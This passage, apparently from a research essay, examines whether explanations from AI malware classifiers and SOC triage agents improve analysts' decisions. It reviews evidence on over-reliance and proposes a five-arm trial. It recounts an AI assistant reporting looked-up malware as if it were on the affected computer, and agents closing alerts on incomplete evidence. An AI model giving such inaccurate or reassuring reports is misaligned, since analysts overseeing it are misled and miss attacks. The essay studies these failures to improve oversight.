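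Suppose the example file is malicious but the classifier calls it benign. An analyst who sees only the verdict may notice the high entropy and the memory-writing imports and investigate. But if the analyst also reads a report that describes the compressed section as typical of an installer and the imports as typical of a debugger, they have an innocent explanation for each sign that might have prompted a closer look. The analyst is then worse off than with no explanation, even though every sentence in the report may be true of programs in general.

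Microsoft's trial is the strongest security evidence that analysts can rely too much on an AI agent, since they missed far more of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared. The agent's verdicts alone, without its explanations, could have caused most or all of that effect. In the CSIRO study, confident wording made people more likely to follow the assistant, and Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically.

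Evidence on the separate effect of explanations has to come from other fields. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance on AI advice, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. It also distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have too much to attend to. A first-line analyst with a long queue is in much the same position, though nobody has measured how explanations affect over-reliance under a SOC's workload.

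If the finding about easy checking applies to malware, the most useful explanations would make claims that an analyst can test in seconds. For example, an analyst can quickly check the claim "The program contacted this server at 14:02" if it links to the line in the sandbox log. With "The compilation date added 0.3 to the score", the analyst cannot easily verify the number or judge whether the date matters.

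The screenshots in the university assistant's reports made checking easier in this way, but readers could use them to verify only part of an argument. In the assistant's one clear error, the alert linked to a known piece of malware as background information. The assistant looked up that malware and reported it as if it had been on the affected computer. A genuine screenshot of the lookup would have confirmed that the malware was dangerous, but not that the computer had it.

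An explanation can also leave out evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five ways of using language models for triage and found a strong link between missed attacks and incomplete evidence gathering. An analyst who checks every statement in a report based on incomplete evidence may find them all correct and still miss the attack. The paper's own system, which uses a separate reviewer and requires stronger evidence before closing an alert, cut the share of attacks missed from 40.4% to 3.1%. This shows that the model became more accurate, but no analysts took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would be better at catching its remaining errors. They might even become worse at it, since they have little reason to keep checking when errors are rare.

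Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduced over-reliance in the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises. A SOC could do this by hiding the verdict until the analyst has looked at the file and recorded a provisional decision. This would add time to every alert and remove much of the benefit of a quick verdict, so it makes more sense for uncertain files or those where a mistake would be serious.

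### What each role needs

Rastogi and colleagues found that the three levels of analyst wanted different things. First-level analysts asked for short summaries, known indicators and a recommended action. Second-level analysts wanted an account that connected alerts across systems and over time. Third-level analysts wanted details of the model, including its uncertainty, but only four took part in the interviews. People in senior and reporting roles also wanted a record of which model version produced an explanation, so they could defend a decision later.

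These are preferences. The evidence that an explanation improves someone's work is much thinner, and its strength depends on the role:

| Role | What people say they want | Best evidence of better work |
|---|---|---|
| First-line analyst | Summary, indicators, next step | In Bono's trial, verdicts with rationales led to more correct decisions on harmless emails but more missed attacks |
| Incident responder | Timeline linking related alerts | None from a controlled study; faster resolution at organisations that adopted Microsoft's assistant |
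| Reverse engineer | Location of suspicious code | Five analysts preferred highlighted functions, but nobody timed their work |
| Model maintainer | Attributions, confidence, balance of evidence | Guo and colleagues reduced errors by retraining on the features that LEMNA identified; Gwak and colleagues found faults in their data |

The evidence for feature attributions is therefore strongest for people who maintain models. They can test an explanation by changing the data or the classifier and measuring the result, whereas a first-line analyst has to judge one file within minutes. Nadeem and colleagues found that only 22.3% of the literature they reviewed was meant to help model designers, so researchers have mostly aimed explanations at analysts, for whom the evidence is weaker. Six studies, including the one that introduced LEMNA, treated designers and analysts as a single group.

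Differences in experience make it harder to choose explanations for first-line analysts. Participants told Rastogi and colleagues that explanations could teach junior staff much as a colleague would. Rajhans recommends written rationales for juniors, even though novices in that study were the ones who trusted them too readily. Juniors may learn more from a rationale that requires them to find the evidence in the log than from one that gives them a conclusion to accept.

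### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers have proposed trials that would fill some of the gaps. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) outlines an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners but leaves it for future work. *ContextBuddy* (2025) compares analysts working alone with two forms of AI support that include SHAP values, and asks participants whether they relied on the explanations. A decisive trial for malware would have to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the verdict.

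A trial could use 40 real files from several SOCs. Two reverse engineers would independently establish what each file does, and the researchers would leave out any file on which the two disagreed. They would choose 20 files that the classifier had called malicious, including eight false alarms, and 20 that it had called benign, including four pieces of malware. All 12 errors should be ones the classifier really made, so that the explanations contain whatever clues a real error leaves. Participants would know the classifier's error rates, as they did in Microsoft's trial.

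Working analysts would join one of five groups at random, with experience balanced across the groups. Everyone would have the file, its sandbox log and the usual tools, plus one of the following:

- no verdict
- the verdict and a calibrated probability
- the verdict, the probability and the features behind the score
- the verdict, the probability and a written report on the program's behaviour, with links to the evidence
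- the verdict, the probability and a report written for a different file with the same verdict

For a random half of the files, every group would also see the file's prevalence and the affected machine's role. The researchers could then compare the benefit of this context with that of each explanation, which would test the fourth view within the same trial.

Over several sessions, analysts would have about five minutes per file to choose whether to close, investigate or escalate. They would also give a reason and point to the evidence for it. Assessors who didn't know which group an analyst belonged to would score the reason using Moosmann and colleagues' two questions. They would give no credit for text copied from the alert unless the analyst also identified supporting evidence. The main results would be the reliance gap for each kind of verdict, the share of missed malware, the time taken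 and the share of decisions that were both correct and well reasoned.

Such a trial would need more people than most studies in this field have had. Suppose that analysts who see only the verdict miss 46% of the malware wrongly called benign, as in Microsoft's trial, and that a useful explanation would reduce this to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions per group is about

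$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.46 \times 0.54 + 0.30 \times 0.70\big]}{(0.46 - 0.30)^2} \approx 140$$

Each analyst would judge four such files, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.2, the trial would need 1.6 times as many decisions as it would if they were independent, or about 57 analysts per group and 285 in all. Microsoft recruited 167, so a vendor or a consortium of SOCs could probably manage this. An independent team should analyse the results and publish its analysis plan in advance.

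Comparing the second group with the third and fourth would show what an explanation adds to a verdict. The fifth group tests whether the explanation's content matters. If analysts in that group agree with the classifier as often as those who see the correct report, and miss as much malware, then the correct report reassures analysts without informing their decisions.
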